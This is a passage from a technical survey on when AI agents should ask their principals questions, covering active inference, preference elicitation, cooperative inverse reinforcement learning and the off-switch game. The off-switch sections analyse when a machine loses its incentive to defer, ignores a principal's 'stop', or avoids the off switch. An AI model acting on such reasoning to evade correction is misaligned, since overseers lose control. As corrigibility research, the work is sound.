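*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* includes a more direct test of whether a system should ask a user or guess. A language model has to write a product description for a simulated user, who wants it to be formal or friendly, short or medium in length, and in bullet points or a paragraph. The system can ask about each preference once, using a fixed question that the user always answers truthfully. The first question it asks carries a penalty of 24 tokens, the second 48 and the third 72. A program then checks the description's length and format, but not its tone.

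The basic rule is to ask about whichever feature has the most uncertainty per token, and to stop when that ratio falls below a threshold. Format, length and tone all start with one bit of uncertainty, so the rule gives no reason to ask about format before tone. The researchers therefore also tested a version that weighted the uncertainty by 1 for format, 0.6 for length and 0.25 for tone.

With the best threshold they found, 0.01, the weighted rule works out as follows.

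| Question | Weighted uncertainty per token | Above 0.01? |
|---|---|---|
| Format, asked first | 1/24 = 0.042 | Yes |
| Length, asked second | 0.6/48 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| Tone, asked third | 0.25/72 = 0.003 | No |

The system asks about format and length and then writes. On 24 new tasks, nine of its descriptions (37.5%) passed the check, compared with one (4.2%) when it asked nothing. It used about 219 tokens per task when it asked, instead of 112.

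Asking clearly helped, but the system relied on the researchers' weights to identify useful questions. These weights stand in for the value of information, which the basic rule doesn't measure. The three features are independent, so the system asks the same two questions in every task regardless of the first answer, and a short form would work just as well.

In the paper's Twenty Questions experiments, seven language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to identify a hidden item by asking about its attributes. They made steady progress but used more questions than the best possible strategy would have. The experiments tested how well 2025 language models asked questions by themselves, without using expected free energy to choose them, so the results provide little evidence about active inference agents.

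The paper warns that better questioning could also help someone extract sensitive information or build profiles of users. It recommends consent for collecting personal data and limits on sensitive follow-up questions.

### Choosing a person over another source

In all these systems, the designers decided in advance that the agent would learn about the person from that person's responses. AIDA can choose which setting to try next, but learns the wearer's taste only from appraisals. Gautheron and colleagues' system can choose only which question to ask. PUMA can decide not to ask a question, but its new evidence always comes from the client's reply. The writing system chooses between asking the user and guessing.

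*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* sets out the wider choice in theory. Its general procedure compares asking the user with searching a document or using a software tool, and picks the option with the best score after subtracting a penalty for each. But the writing experiment had no documents or tools, and the researchers switched tools off in the Twenty Questions experiments to measure what the models could do without help.

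These experiments therefore can't show whether an uncertain agent would turn to its principal when it had another way to find out. A simple test would be to let the agent in AIDA either look up how the wearer had adjusted the volume in the past or try a new setting and wait for an appraisal. If the old adjustments revealed as much about the wearer's taste as a trial would, and looking them up had no penalty, the lookup would have lower expected free energy whenever a trial risked a bad appraisal.

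## Active preference elicitation: choosing the best question

*Active preference elicitation* methods choose which questions to ask a person so that they can learn the person's preferences from only a few. Many of them score questions using a measure that the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 for choosing experiments. An elicitation system can only ask, so it never has to decide between asking its principal and finding out in some other way.

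### The loop

Suppose a robot fetches plates from a kitchen table. Its owner cares about how fast the arm moves and how close it passes to obstacles, but the robot doesn't know how much each matters. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues describe such preferences in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) as a list of weights, $\omega$, one for each feature of a movement. A movement's value is the weighted sum of its features. The robot learns the weights by showing its owner two movements at a time and asking which is better.

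1. The robot starts with a belief about the weights, stored as a large sample of possible values.
2. It generates candidate questions. In the paper's simulations, these were 500,000 randomly generated pairs of movements.
3. It scores each candidate, using its belief and an answer model. Here the answer model is the noisily rational choice rule.
4. It asks the question with the best score.
5. It updates its belief with Bayes' rule.
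6. It returns to step 2, unless no question is worth its penalty or the robot has reached a limit set by the designer.

The robot picks one question at a time because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable in general. If it chooses from a finite set of questions and sampling errors are negligible, it needs at most about 2.3 times as many questions as the best sequence to get 90% as much information.

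### An unsure robot and a sure person

The score in step 3 is the mutual information between the weights and the answer. If $a$ is the question and $o$ the answer, it is

$$I(\omega;o\,|\,a) = \underbrace{H[Q(o|a)]}_{\text{how unsure the robot is of the answer}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(\omega)}\big[H[P(o|\omega,a)]\big]}_{\text{how unsure the person would be}}$$

This is the formula for epistemic value given earlier, with the weights as the hidden fact. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the reply. The second is the answer's ambiguity, which is high when even someone with definite preferences would find the choice difficult. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict.

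For the question "morning or evening?" at even odds, the two terms are 0.693 and 0.325 nats, and their difference is the 0.368 calculated earlier. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a car asks its owner to choose between merging at 24.9 and 25.1 mph. Both terms are then close to 0.693, so their difference is close to zero.

### Volume removal and the identical options

Before 2019, a popular score in robotics was *volume removal*. After an answer, the robot multiplies the probability of each possible set of weights by the probability that a person with those weights would give that answer. The total is now less than one, and the missing part is the "volume" that the answer has removed. The method chooses the question that removes the most on average, which works out as

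$$V(a) = 1 - \sum_o Q(o|a)^2$$

This score depends only on how evenly the robot's forecast is spread over the possible answers, not on how sure the person would be. With two options, it reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever the robot thinks both answers equally likely, and the easiest way to achieve that is to show the same option twice. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options is always among the highest-scoring, even though the robot learns nothing from the answer.

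Suppose the appointment assistant is already 80% sure that the user prefers the morning. If it asks, it expects the answer "morning" 74% of the time, so the question scores 0.385 under volume removal. A choice between two identical morning slots scores 0.5, so an assistant using volume removal would ask that instead. Under mutual information, the question about the user's preference scores 0.248 nats and the choice between identical slots scores zero.

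Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the optimisation was difficult, so search programs usually got stuck on another question, often an informative one, before they reached the pointless one. A better search could therefore make the method perform worse.

### Testing the two scores with people

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the scores on 100 simulated users in each of four tasks, including driving a car and moving a robot arm. In all four, they learned the weights faster with mutual information than with volume removal, and the simulated users made fewer wrong choices. But the users made only slightly fewer wrong choices than they did with random questions, so the difficulty of the volume removal questions explains much of the difference.

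They then recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 people for a task with a real Fetch robot. In each task, participants answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced each question. After each question, participants rated how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart.

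People found the mutual information questions easier in all three tasks. Volume removal also produced more pairs they couldn't tell apart, and the difference was statistically significant in the two simulated tasks. At the end of those two tasks, participants compared two movements, one based on the weights learned by each method, and on average preferred the one from mutual information. This last comparison excluded the Fetch robot because computing its best movement would have taken too long.

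This is good evidence that the second term of the score matters to people as well as in theory. But the groups were small, and participants saw no random questions for comparison. They had also ranked the features by importance beforehand, to encourage consistent answers. The answer model might be less accurate for someone who had not thought about the task.

### When to stop

Bıyık and colleagues also give each question a penalty, $c(a)$, for the time and effort it takes to answer. The robot picks the question with the highest $I(\omega;o|a) - c(a)$ and stops when even the highest value is negative. Their proof that this rule is optimal compares stopping only with asking a list of questions chosen in advance. A robot that can react to a surprising answer may do better.

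The rule can end the questions too soon, as the appointment assistant shows. When the assistant is 95% sure that the person prefers the morning, another question is worth 0.080 nats. This is less than the penalty of 0.1, so under the rule it stops. But there is a 14% chance that the answer would be "evening", which would make a second question worth 0.327 nats. If the assistant asks once, and asks again only after hearing "evening", it gains 0.012 nats on average after penalties, which is tiny but better than stopping.

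Gautheron and colleagues noticed the same weakness in the rule they used for trivia questions. They suggest continuing instead until the remaining uncertainty falls below a chosen level. With a level of 0.1 nats, the assistant would keep asking when it is 95% confident, where it still has 0.199 nats of uncertainty, and stop at about 99%. Under either rule, the designer has to choose a number. As a rough guide for a bell-shaped belief about a single quantity, they say that a minimum gain of 0.1 nats requires each question to reduce the standard deviation by about 10%.

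### Language models that choose their questions

A short list of weights can describe preferences about a robot arm, but not a person's taste in films. In *BED-LLM* (2025), Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues run the same loop with a language model in place of the list. The model writes a varied set of hypotheses, such as possible descriptions of the user's taste, then discards any hypothesis under which any earlier answer would have had a probability below 20%. The remaining hypotheses get equal weight. The model also proposes the questions, and its probabilities for each answer are used to calculate the two terms of the score.

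The example comes from the game Twenty Questions. The model already has the information that the secret person is a man born in the 20th century. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Candidate question | Uncertainty of the answer | Uncertainty if the person were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
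| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Most earlier methods for language models assumed that each hypothesis determines the answer exactly, which removes the second term. They would score the question about heavy metal nearly as high as the one about Europe. Volume removal has the same flaw. In an example from Choudhury and colleagues, a system meant to learn someone's taste in films might ask for their favourite ice cream, because the answer is hard to predict.

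They tested the method on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things, with six language models. On average, it found the right answer 37.4 percentage points more often than prompting the model to ask good questions.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Reasoning in writing before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
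| Its own judgement of which candidate was most informative | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| The least predictable answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Information gain, without discarding contradicted hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The setup in the last row did worse than plain prompting on two of the three sets. Without the check, models kept proposing hypotheses that earlier answers had ruled out. In one game, GPT-4o-mini still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after learning that the target was male. Choosing questions with a good score helps little if the system doesn't update properly on the answers.

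The method is also slower. With the model Qwen2.5-72B, the 100 animal games took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes for plain prompting.

In the test of preference learning, the system asked five multiple-choice questions about films and then recommended ten. A language model playing one of 200 invented users rated the recommendations. Choosing questions by information gain led to better ratings than plain prompting, but by a smaller margin than in the guessing game. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer gave no improvement. The benefit of information gain was clearest when the simulated user ran on a different model from the questioner, which is encouraging because a real user would also answer differently from what the questioner predicts. But the experiment included no real users, and the language models dated from 2024.

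Other researchers use similar ideas to train models. *CLAIM* (2026) simulates the user's reply to each candidate question and measures how much the reply narrows the range of answers that several language models then give to the original request. The question that narrows the range most becomes training data. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model on user profiles arranged so that it learns to ask general questions, such as about a favourite genre, before specific ones, such as about a particular artist. This method does not calculate information gain. A trained model can ask quickly, but it does not compute an explicit score that would explain why it chose a question.

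### Where the two scores coincide

An active inference agent can be made to choose exactly the same questions. Suppose its prior preferences are flat, so that each of $n$ possible observations has probability $1/n$. The pragmatic value of every action is then $-\ln n$, and expected free energy becomes

$$G(a) = \ln n - I(s;o\,|\,a)$$

The constant $\ln n$ is the same for every action, so the action with the lowest expected free energy has the most information gain. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues derive this result in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (2021) by setting the log preferences to zero, which has the same effect on the ranking. They also show that without the information term, the agent maximises expected utility. If each question carries a penalty $c(a)$, the active inference score becomes $I(s;o|a) - c(a)$, the score that Bıyık and colleagues use,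 minus the constant.

The match depends on the two systems having the same answer model and the same unknowns. An elicitation system counts only information about the quantity its designer wants to learn. An active inference agent, in the standard form, counts information about every hidden fact in its generative model. If that model included the user's taste in desserts, the question about ice cream would score well. The match also requires the agent to always take the action with the best score instead of drawing one at random.

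### Asking against acting

The remaining difference is the set of available actions. An elicitation system compares questions with each other, and its designer decides when it stops by setting a fixed limit or a penalty. Another program handles what happens afterwards. An active inference agent compares asking a question with everything else it could do, including booking the appointment.

In the appointment example below, both systems start at even odds and correctly assume that answers are right 90% of the time. Each question carries a penalty of 0.1. The elicitation system asks until no question is worth the penalty, and a separate program then books the likelier slot. The active inference agent plans one step ahead, always takes the best-scoring action and sees the principal's reaction to a booking. The total penalty is the average combined penalty for questions and wrong bookings.

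| Penalty for a wrong booking | Questions, elicitation | Questions, active inference | Total cost, elicitation | Total cost, active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The elicitation system asks 2.4 questions on average regardless of how harmful a mistake is, because its score contains no penalty for a wrong booking. The active inference agent asks more as mistakes become more harmful, and in this example it never asks more than the elicitation system. Asking less works better when the penalty is 1. When the penalty is 2, the agent would do better to ask more. When the penalty is 0.5, it guesses, and both systems do equally badly compared with asking once and then booking, which would lose only 0.15.

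Neither system avoids the useless questions about the principal's reason for wanting a slot, because both value information for its own sake.

REVOIR, the system Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues present in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), also compares asking with acting, but it scores a question by the value of information instead of by information gain. It lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's reply to each candidate question, and estimates how much that reply would improve its final answer. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of reading the question and replying. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) formulates the same trade-off in theory, for a language model that has information about what users in general prefer but not about what the current user prefers.

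The first test of REVOIR used ambiguous questions from a set of 2,000, with a language model playing the user. It compared REVOIR with two other systems. One was otherwise similar but scored questions by information gain minus a penalty for the messages, and the other asked until its uncertainty was low enough. With GPT-5.4-mini, and with no chance for the user to correct the final answer, both were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions, so most of the extra questions made little difference to the answer.

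The researchers then let the user correct a wrong answer, so the model could also learn what the user meant by giving an answer and seeing whether it was corrected. In tests with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total after this change. The appointment assistant books on a guess for the same reason when a mistake would do little harm.

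In the second test, a simulated household robot prepared meals for users with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR beat a system that always asked by about 6 percentage points, but only when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it matched that system while asking an eleventh as many questions.

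Ordinary reasoning models had the opposite problem. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, it asked very little, and more time to reason generally made it ask even less. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it spent the extra effort improving its answer rather than checking whether it had understood the request. They have not yet tested REVOIR on real users, although in 72 of 89 cases human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer.

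None of these experiments included an agent that minimises expected free energy, a score that combines information gain with the expected outcome. But they support the general point that a system wastes fewer questions if it compares asking with acting. Unlike an elicitation system, an active inference agent makes that comparison, so it should waste fewer questions, provided that its prior preferences reflect how harmful a mistake is. If they understate that harm, the agent will ask fewer questions only because it guesses instead.

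An elicitation system is easier to predict than an active inference agent. The designer can inspect the candidate questions, limit their number, and be certain that the system will do nothing to the principal except ask. To predict whether an active inference agent will ask, the designer also has to know its other options, what it expects to learn from each, and the scale of its prior preferences.

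## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: asking because the answer helps

REVOIR avoids useless questions because its designers programmed it to weigh each question's value against its burden. An *assistance game* builds that comparison into the machine's goal. The machine receives the same reward as its principal but doesn't know what produces it, so a question is worthwhile when the answer helps the machine get more reward.

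### The rules of the game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced these games under the name CIRL. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. A robot could use it to learn that someone wants coffee in the morning, but it wouldn't help that person if the robot then wanted coffee for itself. In CIRL, the robot's one permanent goal is therefore to increase the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what the person wants.

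The game has these parts:

- world states, $s$, and a rule for how actions change them
- at each step, an action for the principal, $a^H$, and one for the machine, $a^R$
- a parameter $\theta$, which stands for the principal's preferences and which the machine can't observe
- a reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which goes to both players
- a prior belief about $\theta$ and the starting state, which both players know
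- a discount factor, $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less.

In the appointment example, $\theta$ is "morning" or "evening". The machine can ask or book a slot, and the principal can name one. A wrong booking lowers both players' reward by $c$, and a question lowers it by $k$.

Solving the game means finding the pair of strategies with the highest expected total reward. When two cooperating players each hold private information, that pair is usually far too hard to compute. But here the principal's only private information is $\theta$, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which a single agent acts without seeing the whole state. That agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. The coordinator gives the machine an action and the principal a rule,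 such as "name the slot you prefer". The hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, so ten world states and two possible preferences make 20 hidden states. The best strategies depend only on the current world state and the machine's belief about $\theta$.

This solution assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies in advance, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a real person to follow one. A designer can instead fix a model of how the principal behaves and look for the machine's best response to it. This problem is also a POMDP, and its solution is Wei's Bayes-optimal agent.

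### Why a question earns nothing by itself

The reward function contains no term for learning. A question affects the total reward only through its immediate penalty and the better actions it leads to later. In the appointment example, asking once changes the expected total by $0.4c - k$, as under Howard's rule. If no later decision in the game depends on why the principal wants the morning, asking for the reason changes the expected total by $-k$, so the machine never asks.

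Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) found in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* that agents can learn to ask questions from shared reward alone. They trained pairs of neural-network agents in a tiny L-shaped grid that held one object, worth 1 point if it was the right kind and −1 if it was not. One agent, the principal, always knew which kind was right, while the other, the assistant, knew in only half of the tasks. The agents couldn't send messages and saw only the neighbouring squares.

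During training, the pair invented a way to ask and answer a question. An assistant that didn't know which kind of object was right moved to where the principal could see it. The principal then moved until it saw the object, and took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it. The assistant's actions earned 0.5 points on average, which is what it would get by collecting every right object and no wrong ones, if half were right. The principal's movements reduced the pair's score by about 0.1 points.

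The questions emerged partly because, in the researchers' setup, the assistant sometimes already knew the answer, so the principal had a reason to wait and see whether it needed help. If the principal had known that the assistant never knew the answer, the principal could have volunteered it. In another of their experiments, which also penalized the principal's movements, the assistant learned the task partly from the principal staying still.

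A principal and an appointment assistant could do the same. Suppose both take silence to mean "morning", and suppose speaking up carries the same penalty of 0.1 as a question. The principal has to speak only half the time, so the expected penalty is 0.05 instead of 0.1. The best pair of strategies in this game contains no questions, even though the assistant starts out completely unsure.

### A principal who teaches

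The principal in an assistance game gains whenever the machine learns, so it has a reason to choose actions for what they reveal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a game about office supplies. A person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ ranges from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items. The robot sees them, then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one.

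Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that saw this would infer a real preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

Making one of each is better for the person when $\theta$ is between $41/92$ and $51/92$, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone expects the person to do this only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. So the robot's assumption is wrong, even though both it and the person are rational and have the same goal.

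Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people teaching a robot to navigate a grid, using 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that collected the most reward. It did best when it assumed that its teacher was moderately noisy. It learned nothing when it assumed that the teacher acted at random, and it learned less when it assumed a perfect teacher, because many different preferences would then lead to the same path.

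Modeling the principal as a passive source leaves out this incentive to teach, and that can make a robot impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the next block must go at the side for the first shape, but can go at the side or on top for the second.

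Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.3. The person puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is acting alone expects this move every time for the first shape and half the time for the second, so its belief in the first shape rises to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5} = 0.46$$

The robot still considers the second shape more likely, so it completes that one. It would have done the same if the person had put a block on top, so the person had no way to stop it from building the wrong shape. A robot that expects the person to teach treats the side block as a deliberate signal and builds the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that such reasoning identifies the goal in one step, but only for a restricted class of games in which each goal has a distinguishing action.

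### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, contains the best-known result about assistance games. In the game, a machine can act at once, which is worth $U$ to its principal, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by announcing the action and waiting for the principal to allow it or press the off switch. The principal knows $U$, while the machine has only a belief about it.

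Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the principal allows an action worth $U$. The machine's incentive to defer is the expected value of deferring minus the value of its best alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

The first theorem in the paper covers a rational principal, who allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Let $G$ be the expected gain from the cases where the action is good, and $L$ the expected loss from the cases where it is bad. Acting is worth $G - L$. Deferring is worth $G$, because the principal prevents every loss. Therefore

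$$\Delta = G - \max\{G - L,\, 0\} = \min\{L,\, G\}$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring avoids the loss $L$ from acting and keeps the gain $G$ that switching off would give up.

Suppose an action is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.6, so the incentive to defer is 0.4. If the machine were 99% sure that the action was good, it would still gain 0.01 by deferring.

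The machine gains from deferring only if it treats the principal's decision as evidence about $U$. If its designer models the off switch as triggered at random, the expected value of deferring is the probability that the machine is allowed to act times $\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never higher than the better of acting and switching off.

### When the principal can be wrong

In the same example, suppose the principal judges correctly with the same probability $p$ whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth $0.6p - 0.4(1-p)$. The last column of the table shows how much information the principal's decision would provide about whether the action is good.

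| Chance that the principal is right | Value of deferring | Incentive to defer | Information, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.673 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.355 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.019 |
| 50% | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The incentive to defer vanishes when the principal's accuracy is 60%, which is also the machine's confidence that the action is good. If the machine thinks the action is good with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least 0.5, and the principal judges correctly with probability $p$, the incentive is $p - q$. The machine therefore defers only while it considers the principal's judgement better than its own.

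The machine's incentive to defer therefore weakens as it learns. Once the machine is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 0.9, while deferring to a principal who is right 90% of the time is worth 0.85. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine that is certain of the principal's preferences defers only to a principal who never makes a mistake. Their example of a machine that should not defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool.

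The incentive can be negative only because deferring commits the machine to following the principal's decision. If the machine could hear the decision and then overrule it, listening would never be worse than acting straight away. But a machine that was 95% sure would go ahead even after hearing "stop", just as the appointment assistant would book the morning slot even after hearing "evening". Such a machine might ask for the principal's opinion whenever asking had no drawback, and then ignore the answer.

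If a bad outcome would be harmful enough, a machine that doesn't trust its principal may switch itself off instead of acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief about $U$ and to principals who judge good and bad actions with different accuracy. Suppose the bad outcome in the example is worth −10 instead of −1. Acting is then worth −3.4, and deferring to a principal who is right 90% of the time is worth 0.14, so the machine defers. If the principal is right less than about 87% of the time, the machine switches itself off. A machine with little trust in its principal is therefore dangerous mainly when it expects its action to be good.

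For a bell-shaped belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply the principal's approval rises with the action's value. A correction is a decision that goes against the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely the principal's decisions follow $U$. The second term is what the machine would lose if corrections came at random.

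Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence. The formula might suggest making the machine as unsure as possible, but doing so made it less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that the machine in Wängberg and colleagues' version never learns the principal's preferences. In their own version, it learns them from the principal's choices. They prove that when the principal sometimes makes mistakes, the machine will stay under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about those preferences instead of relying on a single best estimate. They also show that a person who must choose between options they can't compare will look irrational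 to the machine. By the formula above, this weakens the machine's reason to defer.

The theorem also assumes that the machine's model of the principal is correct, which it is not in Carey's examples, and that the machine has no other source of information about the objective.

### When the two see different things

A rational principal can still make a poor decision if the machine has information that the principal lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that the machine may then have reason to avoid the off switch, even though it and the principal have the same goal.

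In their main example, a machine has obtained code to delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The machine knows whether the code was made for 1.0 (legacy) or 2.0 (modern). All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives both players the payoff below, and not running it gives zero.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
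|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always defers, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is 2, so the person agrees. With these choices, the overall average payoff is 1.

The best pair of strategies earns 1.75. The machine runs legacy code without asking and defers to the person when the code is modern. The person can then infer that any request concerns modern code, and agrees only if the code would run on version 2.0. The machine sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0, which the person would have stopped, but this does little harm.

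Communication could raise the average payoff to 2 in two ways. The machine could tell the person the type of code, and the person could then make every decision. Or the machine could ask which version the computer runs, after which it would know everything relevant and never need permission. Both raise the shared payoff equally, but only the first leaves the person in control, so a machine that asks good questions may defer less.

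Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, and never needs to defer if the person knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. To show this, they add a third version of the operating system, 1.1, and change the payoffs. The machine defers for both kinds of code when the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but for only one kind when the person sees the full number. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 with the full number, because the person can make better use of what a request reveals.

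Allowing the machine to send more messages can have the same effect. In one construction, a single extra message changes the machine from always deferring to almost never deferring. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise in practice. They also point out that the shared payoff may omit some of what a person cares about, in which case a machine that avoids the off switch to raise that payoff could do real harm.

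### AssistanceZero

Experiments with assistance games were very small for a long time, usually with around ten possible goals, because planning under uncertainty is demanding. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger game in Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant tries to help. The grid allows more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Both players gain a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point each time either does so incorrectly.

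PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. Early in training, the assistant placed most of its blocks wrongly, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. But they warn that this is no longer an assistance game, and that such an assistant could gain by stopping the person from building.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action. A search program, adapted from the game-playing system AlphaZero, then uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions. It updates its estimate of the house after each simulated action by the person, so an action that would reveal more about the plan can score well because it leads to better actions later.

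They first tested the assistants with a simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's block actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

Models that assumed people build as efficiently as possible predicted real players badly and worked much too fast. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined planning with imitation of five real players to simulate a person.

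Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house four more times, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had removed one or two.

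This is good evidence that a machine can play a large assistance game well enough to help real people. It provides little evidence about asking, because the assistant could only move, place blocks, remove them or do nothing. It learned from watching the person and from corrections. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the same method to chatbots by treating each message as an action. They expect that the chatbot would then have reason to ask clarifying questions, but they have not tested this.

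### What a learning pair can guarantee

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to learn to play well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first such guarantees for efficient algorithms in repeated assistance games. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, then the assistant sees the action and responds. Both receive the same reward. Preferences can change from round to round, but not in reaction to earlier play.

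They compare the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight. Over many rounds, their algorithms earn on average at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best fixed pair's total. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most experts doubt.

The guarantee takes many rounds to become useful. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall from the 63% level grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant start with a shared codebook for translating sequences of the person's actions into strategies for the assistant, the total shortfall grows as $T^{1/2}$, so four times as many rounds are enough.

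The person has to follow an algorithm too. The algorithm works out a good strategy for both players from the person's past preferences, and the person plays their half of it. Real people don't act this way, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### How assistance games differ from active inference

The table compares an optimal player of an assistance game with an agent that minimises expected free energy in its standard form.

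| | Assistance game | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Why the machine values information | It leads to better actions later | The score rewards it directly |
| Useless questions | Never worth asking | Worth asking if the information outweighs the penalty |
| The principal | A player who may teach | Usually a source of observations |
| The machine's goal | The principal's reward, by definition | Its own prior preferences, which a designer has to link to the principal's |

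An assistance game never sums information and reward, so it doesn't need a rate for converting one into the other. Tripling every penalty in the appointment example changed the one-step active inference assistant's choice from guessing to asking. The same change would not affect the choice of a machine in an assistance game, because the value of the answer and the penalty for asking would both triple.

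The disadvantage is that the machine has to plan how it would act after each possible answer to see that a question is worthwhile, and exact planning of this kind is computationally intractable in most realistic problems. Without such planning, a machine that seeks only reward never gives up reward to ask, like Wei's naive agent. An information bonus gives it a reason to ask, but also leads it to ask some bad questions.

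In the off-switch example, the machine shouldn't ask a principal who is right 60% of the time, because the answer would provide 0.019 nats of information but wouldn't increase the expected reward. But a machine in an assistance game doesn't value information for its own sake, so it has no reason to ask a question whose answer would help only with later decisions that its designer left out of the model.

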